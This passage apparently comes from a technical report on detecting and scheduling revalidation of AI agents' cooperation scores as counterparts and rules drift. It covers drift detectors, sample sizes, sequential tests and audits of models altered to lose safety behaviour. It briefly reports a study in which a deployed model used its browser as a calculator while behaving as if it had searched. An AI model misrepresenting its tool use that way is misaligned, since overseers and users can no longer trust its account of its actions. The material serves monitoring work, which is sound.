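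Rankings stay accurate in such cases because the main change affects most patients similarly. If an illness becomes twice as common and everyone's risk rises proportionally, the old predictions are too low but still put patients in the right order. But agents can respond very differently to the same change in counterparts, as X and Y did in the earlier example, so operators cannot assume that rankings of agents will stay accurate longer than forecasts of how much each agent will cooperate.

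In a clinical case, ranking (discrimination) declined more than calibration. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) evaluated risk predictions in a very large group at successive points in follow-up. Discrimination among men fell from 0.845 at one year to 0.821 at four, while the average gap between predicted and observed risk stayed at 0.3 percentage points or less. Among women, discrimination fell from 0.863 to 0.838 over the whole follow-up. This is probably because the people at highest risk had already had the event and left the group, so those who remained were harder to tell apart.

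The same could happen on a marketplace that expels its worst defectors. The remaining agents would have more similar cooperation rates, so their scores would rank them less accurately even if each agent behaved as before. An operator who saw the correlation fall could wrongly attribute the drop to changing counterparts.

Clinical models can also lose accuracy through performative shift. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model used with emergency patients, mentions this risk but does not estimate its size. It also cites EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death soon after heart surgery, whose calibration drifted as patient demographics changed.

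In all but the follow-up study, each check tested the same fixed model on new patients, and treatments could change as well. A cooperation forecast, by contrast, concerns the same agent throughout. These studies are good evidence that accuracy in level and accuracy in ranking can decline separately. Their rates of decline depend on hospital admissions and medical practice, so they are unsuitable for predicting decline in agents' scores.

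### Forecasts of misbehaviour at OpenAI

The best evidence on deployed language models concerns misbehaviour towards users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of how often OpenAI's models would misbehave with how often they did after release. To make the forecasts, they took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. After the new model's release, they measured the same rates in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

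The forecasts ordered the rates well, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model, GPT-5.2, even though 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation gave the better forecast for 8 of those 11.

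Williams and colleagues came close to changing an agent's counterparts while keeping the agent fixed. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and, separately, from its own deployment. The model and test environment were the same, so apart from chance, any difference in misbehaviour came from the conversations. If the difference between the conversations had been the only source of error, the largest error among the 20 forecasts would have been a factor of about 2.5.

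These rates are low, so the factor of 2.5 can exaggerate the practical difference. An increase from 20 to 50 bad replies per 100,000 is a change of 0.03 percentage points. Cooperation is usually much more common, and an agent that cooperates 80% of the time could not become 2.5 times as cooperative. The older conversations also included replies written by GPT-5.2, so they differed from the newer ones in more than what users wrote.

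Misbehaviour rates also changed during a single model's deployment. For the median type of misbehaviour, rates varied more within a deployment than between successive models, but for the types that varied most, the differences between models were larger. OpenAI updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the focal agent was not fixed in the sense required here. The variation therefore does not show that a fixed model's behaviour can change as much in a few months as it does when the company replaces the model.

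Williams and colleagues also repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations from OpenAI's own users. Forecasts from the older data still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The larger error is consistent with a loss of validity over two or three years, but WildChat's users also had older models, received free access in exchange for publishing their chats, and may have asked for different things.

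The largest single error involved GPT-5.4 sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and real use, so the age of the conversations probably had little to do with it and the error is not evidence of decay.

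These results are more relevant to AI agents than clinical or personnel studies are, because they include a comparison of the same model on inputs from different populations. However, the inputs came from people asking for help, not agents with their own goals, and the outcomes were rare failures. The results show that a change in the population can measurably affect a model's behaviour, but they can't tell us how long a cooperation score will stay predictive.

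### Cooperation among people

Researchers have studied cooperation among people for much longer than among AI agents. A meta-analysis of social-dilemma experiments in the United States between 1956 and 2017 found a slight rise in cooperation. The games resemble those in AI cooperation tests, and the population changed over time because participants in each decade played with their contemporaries.

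Each experiment also used new participants, so the record cannot show whether someone's cooperation score in 1956 would have predicted that person's behaviour decades later, among younger partners. The record combines changes in how people behave with changes in whom they meet, and larger changes could cancel out and leave only a small change in the average.

The 61 years of experiments are more useful as evidence about P3, the claim that populations change in ways that agents respond to. The participants turned over completely many times in that period, yet average cooperation changed only a little. Successive language models can differ much more, as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did in one-shot games, so one year of releases could change an agent's counterparts more than several decades changed the participants in these experiments.

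## Detecting a loss of validity and finding its cause

An operator who relies on a cooperation score has to check it on their own platform, because how quickly the score loses validity is not known. Comparing the score with the agent's recent behaviour can show that the two no longer match, but finding the cause requires a separate experiment.

### Early signs and late outcomes

An operator can log whom an agent meets, as far as the counterparts reveal who they are, and can read a new platform rule the day it appears. Finding out whether the agent cooperated often takes longer. In a test game, the rules define which moves are cooperative, but an agent that promises to deliver goods in 30 days has cooperated only if the goods arrive. In deployment, the outcome of a case, which statisticians call its *label*, is often late or missing.

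Distribution-based drift detectors compare recent inputs to older ones and need no labels, while error-based detectors track how often predictions fail. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe D3, a distribution-based method that trains a classifier to tell recent cases from older ones. If the classifier succeeds, the inputs have probably changed. An operator could apply D3 to counterparts' agent cards and opening offers to get an alarm before any of the new deals closed.

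An alarm that the counterparts have changed is only a warning that the score may have lost validity, because the agent may treat the new counterparts as it treated the old ones. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on images distorted in several ways. Only moving the digit within the image consistently caused a harmful rise in errors, although to a person this looks like the mildest change. Chance can also make an unchanged population appear to change. If ten types of counterpart are equally common, two samples of 100 interactions from the same population will differ by a total variation distance of about 0.17 on average.

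An unchanged population does not prove that a score is still valid, either. Webb and colleagues describe a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate. If the factory halves one product's defect rate, the mix of products stays the same but a forecast of 10% defects is now too high. A new platform rule can likewise make a cooperation score wrong while the counterparts stay the same. A detector can also miss a change in the counterparts because, as Lu and colleagues point out, the change may not appear in the features it monitors.

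### How much data a check needs

Suppose an operator wants to know whether an agent's cooperation rate has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70. The usual approach is to compare a sample of interactions from the validation period with a recent one. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each sample needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

interactions. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to a *power* of 80%, meaning that the test detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. The result is about 290 interactions per period.

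For a fall in ranking validity, the unit is the agent, because each agent contributes only one point to the correlation between scores and behaviour. After the standard transformation $z=\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly constant, the requirement is

$$n = 3 + \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(z_1-z_2)^2}$$

agents per period. The table applies both formulas, with 5% tests and 80% power throughout.

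| Change to detect | Data needed in each period |
|---|---|
| One agent's cooperation falls from 0.80 to 0.70 | 290 interactions |
| One agent's cooperation falls from 0.80 to 0.75 | 1,090 interactions |
| Correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, different agents each time | 276 agents |
| Correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, same agents both times | 65 agents |

A busy agent might have 290 interactions in a day, but few operators could find 276 different agents, and Kumar and colleagues had 41 models. With 12 agents, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.83, and a comparison of two such samples would detect a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 only about 8% of the time. Recording more interactions per agent would make each agent's measurement more precise but would not increase the number of agents in the correlation. An operator with a dozen agents can therefore monitor their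 levels well but has little chance of noticing a moderate loss of ranking validity.

The formulas assume independent data. If 276 agents are 23 copies of each of 12 models, and the copies' instructions don't change how they cooperate, the sample has only 12 independent points, and the wide interval above applies. Interactions can be dependent too, since a betrayal in round 2 affects the rest of the match. If the correlation between rounds of the same match is 0.3, then 29 matches of ten rounds provide only as much information about the cooperation rate as 78 independent interactions.

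The check on ranking needs far fewer agents if the operator measures the same ones in both periods. An agent that was unusually cooperative for its score last year will probably be so again this year, so much of the chance variation affects the correlation between score and behaviour equally in both periods and cancels out when the operator compares the two. The figure of 65 agents is based on a correlation of 0.8 between behaviour in the two periods. If that correlation is 0.5, the operator needs about 156.

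### An error-based detector

A comparison of two periods gives an answer only at the end of the second. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, propose a detector that updates after every case. They designed it for classifiers and gave it a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one. To monitor cooperation, an operator can give it a 1 for each defection instead:

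1. Set $X_t$ to 1 if the agent defects in interaction $t$, and to 0 if it cooperates.
2. Update the long-run average $\hat{p}_t$ of all the values so far.
3. Update a recent average, $Z_t = 0.8\,Z_{t-1} + 0.2\,X_t$. The latest interaction gets a weight of one fifth, and the weight of each earlier one shrinks with every step.
4. Calculate how much $Z_t$ varies by chance. After the first few interactions, its standard deviation is $\sigma_t = \sqrt{\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)/9}$.
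5. Raise an alarm if $Z_t > \hat{p}_t + L\sigma_t$, and a warning if it passes half that distance above $\hat{p}_t$.

The operator sets the control limit $L$ according to how many false alarms are acceptable. For an agent that defects 20% of the time, the formula that Ross and colleagues fitted gives a limit of about 2.95 for an average of one false alarm per 400 interactions. This puts the warning line at 0.40 and the alarm line at 0.59. If $Z$ starts at 0.20 and the agent defects four times in a row, $Z$ rises to 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67. The second defection triggers a warning, the third leaves $Z$ just below the alarm line, and the fourth triggers the alarm.

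The detector works well for a sudden collapse. If the defection rate jumped to 70%, the expected value of $Z$ would cross the alarm line after about seven interactions. The detector is much less useful for the fall from 0.80 to 0.70, after which $Z$ would average only 0.30. Alarms would become more frequent, but each would depend on a chance run of defections. The detector can also miss gradual changes because the long-run average slowly adjusts to them. For the same reason, it cannot reveal a score that was wrong from the start unless the operator replaces the long-run average with the defection rate that the score predicts.

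If false alarms are 400 interactions apart on average, an agent with 50 interactions a day would trigger one about every eight days even if its behaviour did not change. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) found that this detector caught changes quickly but raised many false alarms, while two others, DDM and ADWIN, raised few on data that did not change. This may be consistent with Ross and colleagues' claim that they can control the false alarm rate, because even a controlled rate produces many alarms in a long stream.

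Other detectors can also raise false alarms. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) reports that DDM's false-positive rate on an electricity-price dataset was 0 with three types of classifier and 1 with two others. On an airline dataset, both error-based and distribution-based detectors raised false alarms. An operator should therefore test a detector on a period when nothing changed before relying on its alarms.

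### A test that allows continuous monitoring

An operator could instead repeat an ordinary test every month, but the chances of a false alarm accumulate. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any change. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this with a *sequential test*, which the operator can check after every interaction. Applied to cooperation, it works as follows:

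1. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest rise in the defection rate that does not matter, and a total false-alarm probability $\delta$.
2. From the validation data, calculate an upper confidence bound $U$ on the old defection rate, using half of $\delta$.
3. After each new interaction, calculate a lower bound $L_t$ on the average defection rate since monitoring began. This bound uses the other half of $\delta$ and comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with the stated probability.
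4. Raise an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

If the rise in defection stays within the tolerance, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most $\delta$. The guarantee also covers behaviour that drifts instead of changing once, if the operator uses a bound designed for drift. Unlike the previous detector, the test compares new behaviour with a fixed baseline, so it can detect slow decay.

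The guarantee makes the test slower. Suppose an agent defected in 200 of 1,000 validation interactions, $\delta$ is 5% and the tolerance is 5 points. The upper bound on the defection rate is about 0.225, so the alarm line is at 0.275. If the true rate rises to 0.30, even an ordinary confidence bound would need about 1,300 new interactions to exceed that line, and a confidence sequence needs more. With no tolerance, the ordinary bound would need only about 140. When the tolerance is close to the size of the change, the test therefore needs far more data than the sequential guarantee alone would suggest.

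The test can also react slowly because it averages everything since monitoring began. If the agent behaves well for 5,000 interactions before its defection rate rises to 0.30, the average reaches the alarm line only after another 15,000. The operator can reduce this delay by starting a fresh test every month, but each new test adds a chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. False alarms are then guaranteed to be at least $1/\delta$ observations apart on average, so guaranteeing an average of at least 400 interactions requires a $\delta$ of 0.25%.

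### Late and missing labels

Ross and colleagues assume that the result of each prediction is known immediately. Bayram and colleagues consider this need for quick feedback the main difficulty with error-based detectors. If an agent has 50 interactions a day and each label takes 30 days to arrive, the agent will have 1,500 more interactions before the operator sees the first evidence of a change. The sequential test works with labels that arrive late or in batches, but it does not shorten this delay.

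When labels arrive late, a drift detector can be worse than none if the operator's response relies on outdated labels. In a malware detection simulation in *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020), a drift detector improved the results considerably when labels arrived immediately. When labels were late, models with a detector such as ADWIN caught less malware than models without one, because what they had learned was already outdated by the time the detector detected the drift. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) also found that detection methods generally performed better when the lag was shorter.

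A more serious problem arises when some labels arrive sooner than others. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that a delay unrelated to the model and the outcome only makes the estimate out of date, while selection that depends on either one biases it. Suppose an agent makes 100 deals a day and cooperates in 80 of them. Victims of a defection complain after 5 days, but a cooperative deal is confirmed only after 30. On day 40, the operator has 700 complaints from the first 35 days and 800 confirmations from the first 10. The apparent cooperation rate is 53%, and any error-based detector would raise an alarm.

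The operator can correct this by counting only deals that are at least 30 days old. Of the 1,000 deals from the first 10 days, 800 were cooperative, which gives the correct rate of 80%. This correction delays the estimate by a month, and it does not help with labels that never arrive. If only dissatisfied counterparts leave feedback, the sample will remain biased however long the operator waits. Deals that the operator blocked because the score predicted trouble will also never have labels.

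To avoid both problems, an operator can choose interactions at random and have someone judge them soon afterwards. A language model could do the judging more cheaply, but its mistakes would make a real fall look smaller. If it misjudges 10% of acts in each direction, rates of 0.80 and 0.70 appear as 0.74 and 0.66, and the sample needed in each period to detect the fall rises from about 290 interactions to about 510. The judge must also stay the same, since the effect of replacing it could be mistaken for a change in the agent.

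### A crossed design for finding the cause

An alarm shows that behaviour has changed but not whether the agent, its counterparts or the rules are responsible. If the operator has updated the agent since validation, comparing its old score with its current behaviour mixes these possible causes. The operator can separate the effects of the agent and its counterparts by testing both the archived version of the agent that earned the score and the current version. Each version plays the same games with the archived panel of counterparts from the original test and with a refreshed panel that represents the current population.

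| Invented scores | Archived panel | Refreshed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Archived agent | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Current agent | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The score has fallen by 26 points from the top left cell to the bottom right. Replacing only the counterparts lowers it by 12 points, which is validity decay in the strict sense because the agent is the same. Replacing only the agent lowers it by 4. The remaining 10 points are the *interaction*, the additional effect of making both changes:

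$$(0.54-0.76)-(0.68-0.80) = -0.10$$

In this example, the update made the agent more sensitive to the new counterparts. These 10 points can't be divided between the agent and the counterparts, because they appear only when both have changed. An operator who skipped one of the mixed cells would mistakenly attribute all 10 to one or the other. Without the cell for the current agent and the archived panel, the operator would attribute 12 points to the counterparts and 14 to the update. Without the cell for the archived agent and the refreshed panel, the operator would attribute 22 to the counterparts and 4 to the update.

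With 290 independent games in each cell, the 12-point effect of the counterparts would be clear, but the 4-point effect of the update could easily be due to chance. Measuring an interaction takes many games because the estimate combines the errors of four scores. Detecting a 10-point interaction with 80% power would take about 635 games per cell, or more than 2,500 in total.

The same design can show whether a ranking of agents still holds. The tester runs several archived agents with both panels and correlates the two sets of scores across agents. A high correlation means that the new counterparts have hardly changed the ranking, even if every score has fallen. If the platform's rules have also changed, the tester can repeat all four cells under the new rules, for a total of eight.

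The archived agent must be the one that earned the score, which is difficult to confirm if its operator rents the model from another company. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, offer a sequential test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original and the current model and scores each reply from 0 to 1. The auditor then uses a small neural network to place bets on how the two sets of scores will differ, starting with one unit of imaginary money. Reaching 20 units is evidence of a change, because the chance of ever doing so is at most 5% if the models behave alike.

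Richter and colleagues used this test on three open-weight models and versions of each that they had trained to lose their safety behaviour. For Llama 3, it detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and detected more strongly altered ones sooner. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. An operator could score cooperative moves in fixed game positions instead of toxic language, but would need the original model or its saved replies. The test can also miss a change that appears only on a few unusual prompts.

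### Incomplete archives and unrepresentative panels

Testers may be unable to fill some cells of the design, because they cannot rerun a retired model that was available only through its developer. If both the archived agent and the archived panel are gone, testers have only the recorded 0.80 from the past and the 0.54 from today, and cannot tell from these how much of the fall is due to the counterparts.

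Testers can reduce this risk by including some counterparts they can keep. They can store open-weight models together with the software and settings used to run them, since hosts may run the same model differently. They can also keep programmed strategies, such as the ones Zúñiga Bolívar's models wrote, and run them unchanged for years. Saved transcripts are a poor substitute, because a recorded counterpart cannot respond if the focal agent makes a different move. However, a panel made up only of easily stored counterparts would leave out many of the commercial models that agents meet.

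Even when the archive is complete, the tester should rerun the top left cell instead of copying the old score. The same agent with the same panel should score about 0.80 again. If it scores 0.74, something in the test itself has probably changed, such as the software that runs the games. Comparing the other cells with the original 0.80 would then be misleading.

Even a refreshed panel differs from deployment, because it includes only counterparts that the tester can obtain, and these do not seek out agents that are easy to exploit. The focal agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test. The operator should therefore compare the cooperation rate in the bottom right cell with the rate in a random sample of the current agent's real interactions. If the agent also cooperates in 54% of the real interactions, the four scores account for the fall. If it cooperates in only 40%, a further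 drop of 14 points comes from something that the test does not reproduce, and refreshing the panel again may not reveal it.

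## Choosing how often to revalidate

It makes sense to schedule some checks, because an operator who waits for an alarm may already have relied on a wrong score for months. More frequent checks shorten the time an operator relies on an outdated score, but checking too often wastes money on studies that find nothing new.

### An interval from a rate of decay

Suppose that ranking validity falls exponentially, losing the same proportion every month. If it starts at $V_0$ and falls at a rate of $\lambda$ per month, it is $V_0e^{-\lambda t}$ after $t$ months. It reaches the lowest value the operator will tolerate, $V_{min}$, after

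$$T = \frac{\ln(V_0/V_{min})}{\lambda}$$

months. The rate follows from the half-life $h$, the time in which validity halves, as $\lambda = \ln 2/h$. The table uses a starting correlation of 0.5 and a floor of 0.3. The half-lives are assumptions, because nobody has measured one for a cooperation score.

| Assumed half-life | Interval | Time left after a three-month study |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.2 months | None |
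| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.4 months |
| 12 months | 8.8 months | 5.8 months |

The last column matters because a study describes the population it sampled, and that population keeps changing while the operator waits for outcomes and analysis. If the half-life is three months, the result is no longer usable by the time it is ready. If it is six months, an operator who always wants a usable result has to start a new study every 1.4 months and run two or three at a time.

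A similar formula applies to errors in level. *The Verification Tax* (2026), which concerns audits of AI models that rarely make mistakes, assumes that a model's calibration error changes by at most $\lambda$ per month. If the auditor tolerates a change of $\delta$, the audit expires after $\delta/\lambda$ months. For medical AI, an assumed rate of 0.01 a month and a tolerance of 0.02 give two months. For financial trading, a faster rate and a stricter tolerance give 17 hours. The data needed per month is proportional to $\lambda/\delta^4$, so halving the tolerance halves the interval but multiplies the monthly data needed by 16.

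### An interval from costs

The first formula leaves the operator to choose the floor. A second method replaces the floor with costs. Suppose that a study costs $C$, and that relying on a score that is $t$ months old loses the operator $kt$ per month through failed deals and poor choices of agent. Over an interval of $T$ months, these losses add up to $kT^2/2$, so the average monthly cost of studies and losses together is

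$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{kT}{2}$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{k}}$$

If $C$ is 40 and $k$ is 5, in thousands of dollars, the best interval is four months. The next table keeps $C$ at 40 and varies the stakes.

| Monthly growth in the rate of loss ($k$) | Best interval | Average monthly cost |
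|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 8 months | 10 |
| 5 | 4 months | 20 |
| 20 | 2 months | 40 |
| 80 | 1 month | 80 |

The best interval halves only when the stakes quadruple. An operator does not need to know $k$ precisely. When $k$ is 5, revalidating every two months or every eight costs 25 a month instead of the minimum of 20, so misjudging $k$ by a factor of four adds only a quarter to the cost.

A delay in getting results is more expensive. If every study takes three months, each score is three months older throughout its use, which adds 15 a month to the cost at any interval. The best interval is still four months, but the operator could pay about 120, three times the original price, for a study with immediate results and be no worse off.

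Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive a formula of the same form for firms that evaluate a deployed agent. Their equivalent of $k$ is the weekly variance of changes in the agent's reliability that the firm's records do not explain, multiplied by a factor that converts uncertainty about reliability into money. This factor grows with the number of sessions the agent handles and the cost of each failure. The simple formula holds only when sampling error is small compared with the drift between evaluations.

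They applied part of this theory to an agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 interviews that human reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. They did not know what an evaluation or a failure cost the firm, so they could not calculate the best interval. Instead, they estimated how long it would take for uncertainty about the agent's reliability to match the largest change they had seen around a software release. They got about five weeks, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks. The agent itself changed during those months, so this is not an estimate of how long a fixed agent's score stays valid.

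Zhang and Esposito also prove that an evaluation has no value if its result cannot change what the firm does. An operator should not pay for a study if it would keep the same agent on the same terms whatever the study found.

The best revalidation interval can depend as much on how the operator uses a system as on how fast it drifts. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) calculates when to renew an insurance contract for an AI that reads mammograms, where renewal includes validating the system again. Under fast drift, the best time to renew is after 11.5 months if the AI screens healthy women and after 25.4 months if it helps with diagnosis. Under slow drift, the figures are 25.4 and 32.0 months. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests a much shorter interval for agents, based on judgement rather than measurement. It argues that approval of a stable classifier may remain justified for years, but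 that an agent in a shifting market may need recertification within weeks.

### Sudden changes

Validity may fall in steps rather than smoothly. In the interview study, reliability changed in a few steps. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed for jumps at the three software releases and an unexplained one in late May, they found no clear drift in the remaining weeks, though they had too little data to rule it out.

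A smooth average can hide such steps. Suppose a score keeps its full validity of 0.5 until a leading model is replaced, then predicts nothing, and the replacement is equally likely to come in any month. Averaged over many platforms, validity falls exponentially, and with a half-life of six months it reaches 0.3 after 4.4 months. But no individual platform has a validity of 0.3 at that point, because validity is still 0.5 on 60% of them and zero on the rest. An operator who revalidates on that date has either run an unnecessary study or relied on a useless score for part of the interval.

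The cost formula still works as an average. If a step comes every 20 months on average and then costs 100 a month until the operator revalidates, the expected rate of loss grows by about 5 a month. The best fixed interval is therefore again four months, at a total cost of about 20 a month. An operator who could tell when the steps happened would do much better. If results were immediate, running one study after each step would reduce the total cost to 2 a month.

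### Fixed dates and triggers

Instead of revalidating on fixed dates, an operator can revalidate when something happens that could make the score wrong. These triggers can save money even if most of them are false alarms. In the last example, if only one trigger in five coincided with a real loss of validity, the studies would cost 10 a month, half the cost of the fixed schedule. Missing a real loss of validity is worse than a false alarm, because the operator then loses 100 a month until the next study. Setting a maximum age for the score limits this loss, so it is sensible to also revalidate when the score reaches that age if no trigger has occurred.

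*Major model releases* are easy to observe but too frequent to use on their own. The lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index changes about every seven weeks, so revalidating after each change would take about seven studies a year, compared with three on the four-month schedule. Many would also come before users had switched. Retirements have a more definite date, but Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice, so a three-month study begun on the day of the announcement would finish a month after the model was retired.

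Changes to platform rules warrant an immediate check because one rule can affect every interaction. If the platform announces a change in advance, a tester can run the games under the new rule before it takes effect.

With a *set population distance*, the operator revalidates once the mix of agents in the focal agent's own interactions has changed by a set amount. The operator can choose this amount from the limits derived earlier. For agent Y, with a tolerance of 5 points, it is about 6% of interactions. Agent X needs this trigger only if a new type of agent arrives.

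An operator with many agents and a limited budget should therefore check some of them more often than others. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) tested this idea on sensors that gradually lose accuracy. An adaptive schedule gave more of the available calibrations to the sensors that drifted fastest, and its best setting reduced the overall mean squared error by 11.4% on average compared with equal intervals. Stable sensors became slightly less accurate or stayed the same.

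### Retraining a model and revalidating a score

Most tests of fixed dates against triggers concern when to retrain a prediction model. In these studies, the model that makes predictions corresponds to the cooperation score, not to the agent. An operator can respond to an old score in several ways:

- *Revalidating* compares the score's predictions with recent behaviour and changes nothing.
- *Recalibrating* corrects the predicted levels but keeps the ranking, as when an operator starts to read a score of 0.80 as a forecast of 0.58.
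- *Rescoring* tests the agent again with new games or counterparts and can change both. This is the closest equivalent to retraining a prediction model.

Retraining the agent is a different matter, because it creates a new focal agent that needs its own score.

In an early simulation, retraining a model whenever its error passed a threshold gave clearly lower errors than retraining it the same number of times at regular intervals. The simulation appears in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a service that Amazon sells for monitoring deployed models, which shows the result only in a graph. The simulated model had one input, and the true relation between input and outcome changed by a random amount after every 100 cases. The threshold applied to the error over the last 100 cases. The changes varied widely in size, so retraining triggered by error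 could skip the small ones. The simulation assumed that retraining was immediate and made the model perfect.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used real data on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict default, then tested four policies on the loans from each year from 2010 to 2018. They assigned a cost of 5 units to each retraining and 1 unit to each recalibration. Under one of the four, the trigger policy, the model was updated only when the borrowers' characteristics had shifted enough, and its recent accuracy determined whether it was recalibrated or retrained.

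| Policy | Ranking (0.5 is guessing) | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Trigger | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

The trigger policy achieved about 60% of the improvement in ranking for about a quarter of the cost of yearly retraining. For a user who needed accurate levels, yearly recalibration was cheaper and better. Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that accuracy fluctuated least from year to year under the trigger policy, but the policies' uncertainty intervals overlap. They also chose the policy's thresholds using results from the same nine years, which a lender in 2010 would not have had.

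Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 3,933 runs, some of them with loans from the same lender. Each policy had the same maximum number of retrainings. When models did not change between retrainings, these were the average accuracies on artificial data after the drift began:

| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Alternating change |
|---|---|---|---|
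| Fixed dates | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| Drift detector (ADWIN) | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| No retraining | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The error threshold used up most of its retrainings on random noise before the real change, while ADWIN often failed to detect gradual change. Triggers did better than fixed dates only when the data alternated between two states, and that advantage could be due to chance. On the loan data, fixed dates also had the highest average accuracy, at 0.704, against 0.692 for ADWIN and 0.667 for the error threshold.

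Dasari's results conflict with the other two studies partly because the comparisons differed. Rahman and Tabassum compared a few well-timed updates with nine yearly ones, whereas Dasari allowed every policy the same number of updates and set the thresholds in advance. Dasari's test is closer to the situation of an operator who has a fixed budget and does not know when the next change will come.

Dasari also found that delays can halve the number of updates. When retraining and deployment took 520 steps and updates were scheduled every 500, every second update was skipped because the previous one was still in progress. The same would happen to an operator who planned to start a three-month study every 2.2 months but could run only one at a time.

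However, all three studies assume that the outcomes needed to measure accuracy are free. For a cooperation score, collecting those outcomes is most of the expense of revalidation, so a trigger based on errors can save only the cost of rescoring. Triggers based on releases, rules or the counterpart mix do not require outcomes, but none of the studies tested them. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the best schedule as depending on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance, so no single policy is likely to be best for every operator.

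### Recurring local validation

Operators also need to check a score in the setting where they will use it. In medicine, *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes *recurring local validation*, in which each hospital tests a prediction model on its own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. This would replace external validation, a test on patients from another population, which researchers often treat as the final proof that a model works. The paper cites a sepsis model from the software company Epic, which reported a ranking accuracy of 0.73 to 0.83 based on three health systems. Later studies found 0.60 to 0.64.

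For a cooperation score, this would mean each platform checks the score against its own counterparts and rules. A hospital can first run a model in "silent mode", recording its predictions without acting on them, and then see what happens to the patients. This part of the proposal does not carry over well, because a counterpart can't respond to an offer the agent never sends. A platform would have to begin with real deals of low value. Youssef and colleagues do not say how often to repeat the tests. They also acknowledge that no validated measure exists for how similar two patient populations are, which makes it hard for one hospital to rely on another's results.

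Cost is an obvious objection to frequent revalidation. If 50 platforms each paid 40 for a study every four months, they would together spend 500 a month. They could save much of this by sharing one response profile. Each platform would weight the profile by its own mix of counterparts and check the forecast against a random sample of its own interactions. Only platforms with unusual rules would need to repeat the games.

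Local results may also be hard to compare. If an agent scores 0.80 on one platform and 0.65 on another, the difference may come from the counterparts, the rules or the people who judged its behaviour. In the interview study, for example, one reviewer rated the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another. The agent's average rating showed almost no trend after the stricter reviewer joined, but once Zhang and Esposito corrected for the reviewers, they found that its reliability was rising by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. They could correct for this because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. Platforms could similarly share some judges and include a few identical programmed counterparts in every test.

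Finally, a small platform may have too little data to rely on alone. Suppose it observes 50 independent interactions and finds a cooperation rate of 0.70, with a standard error of 6.5 points. The shared profile predicts 0.80 and is typically wrong by 5 points on any one platform. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives 0.76, with a standard error of 4 points. This improves the estimate of an agent's cooperation rate but not the ranking of agents, for which small platforms would have to pool their results.

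### A dated validity statement

Buyers can judge whether an old score still applies only if the tester recorded the conditions under which it was valid. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes giving each agent's test results a validity interval and a machine-readable list of changes that would void them. The list includes a change to the model or the software around it, the removal of a critical control, and new ways for agents to delegate tasks to each other. The proposal also requires a monitoring plan and cites NIST AI 800-4, a US standards agency publication, on the difficulty of detecting drift and collecting logs from deployed systems.

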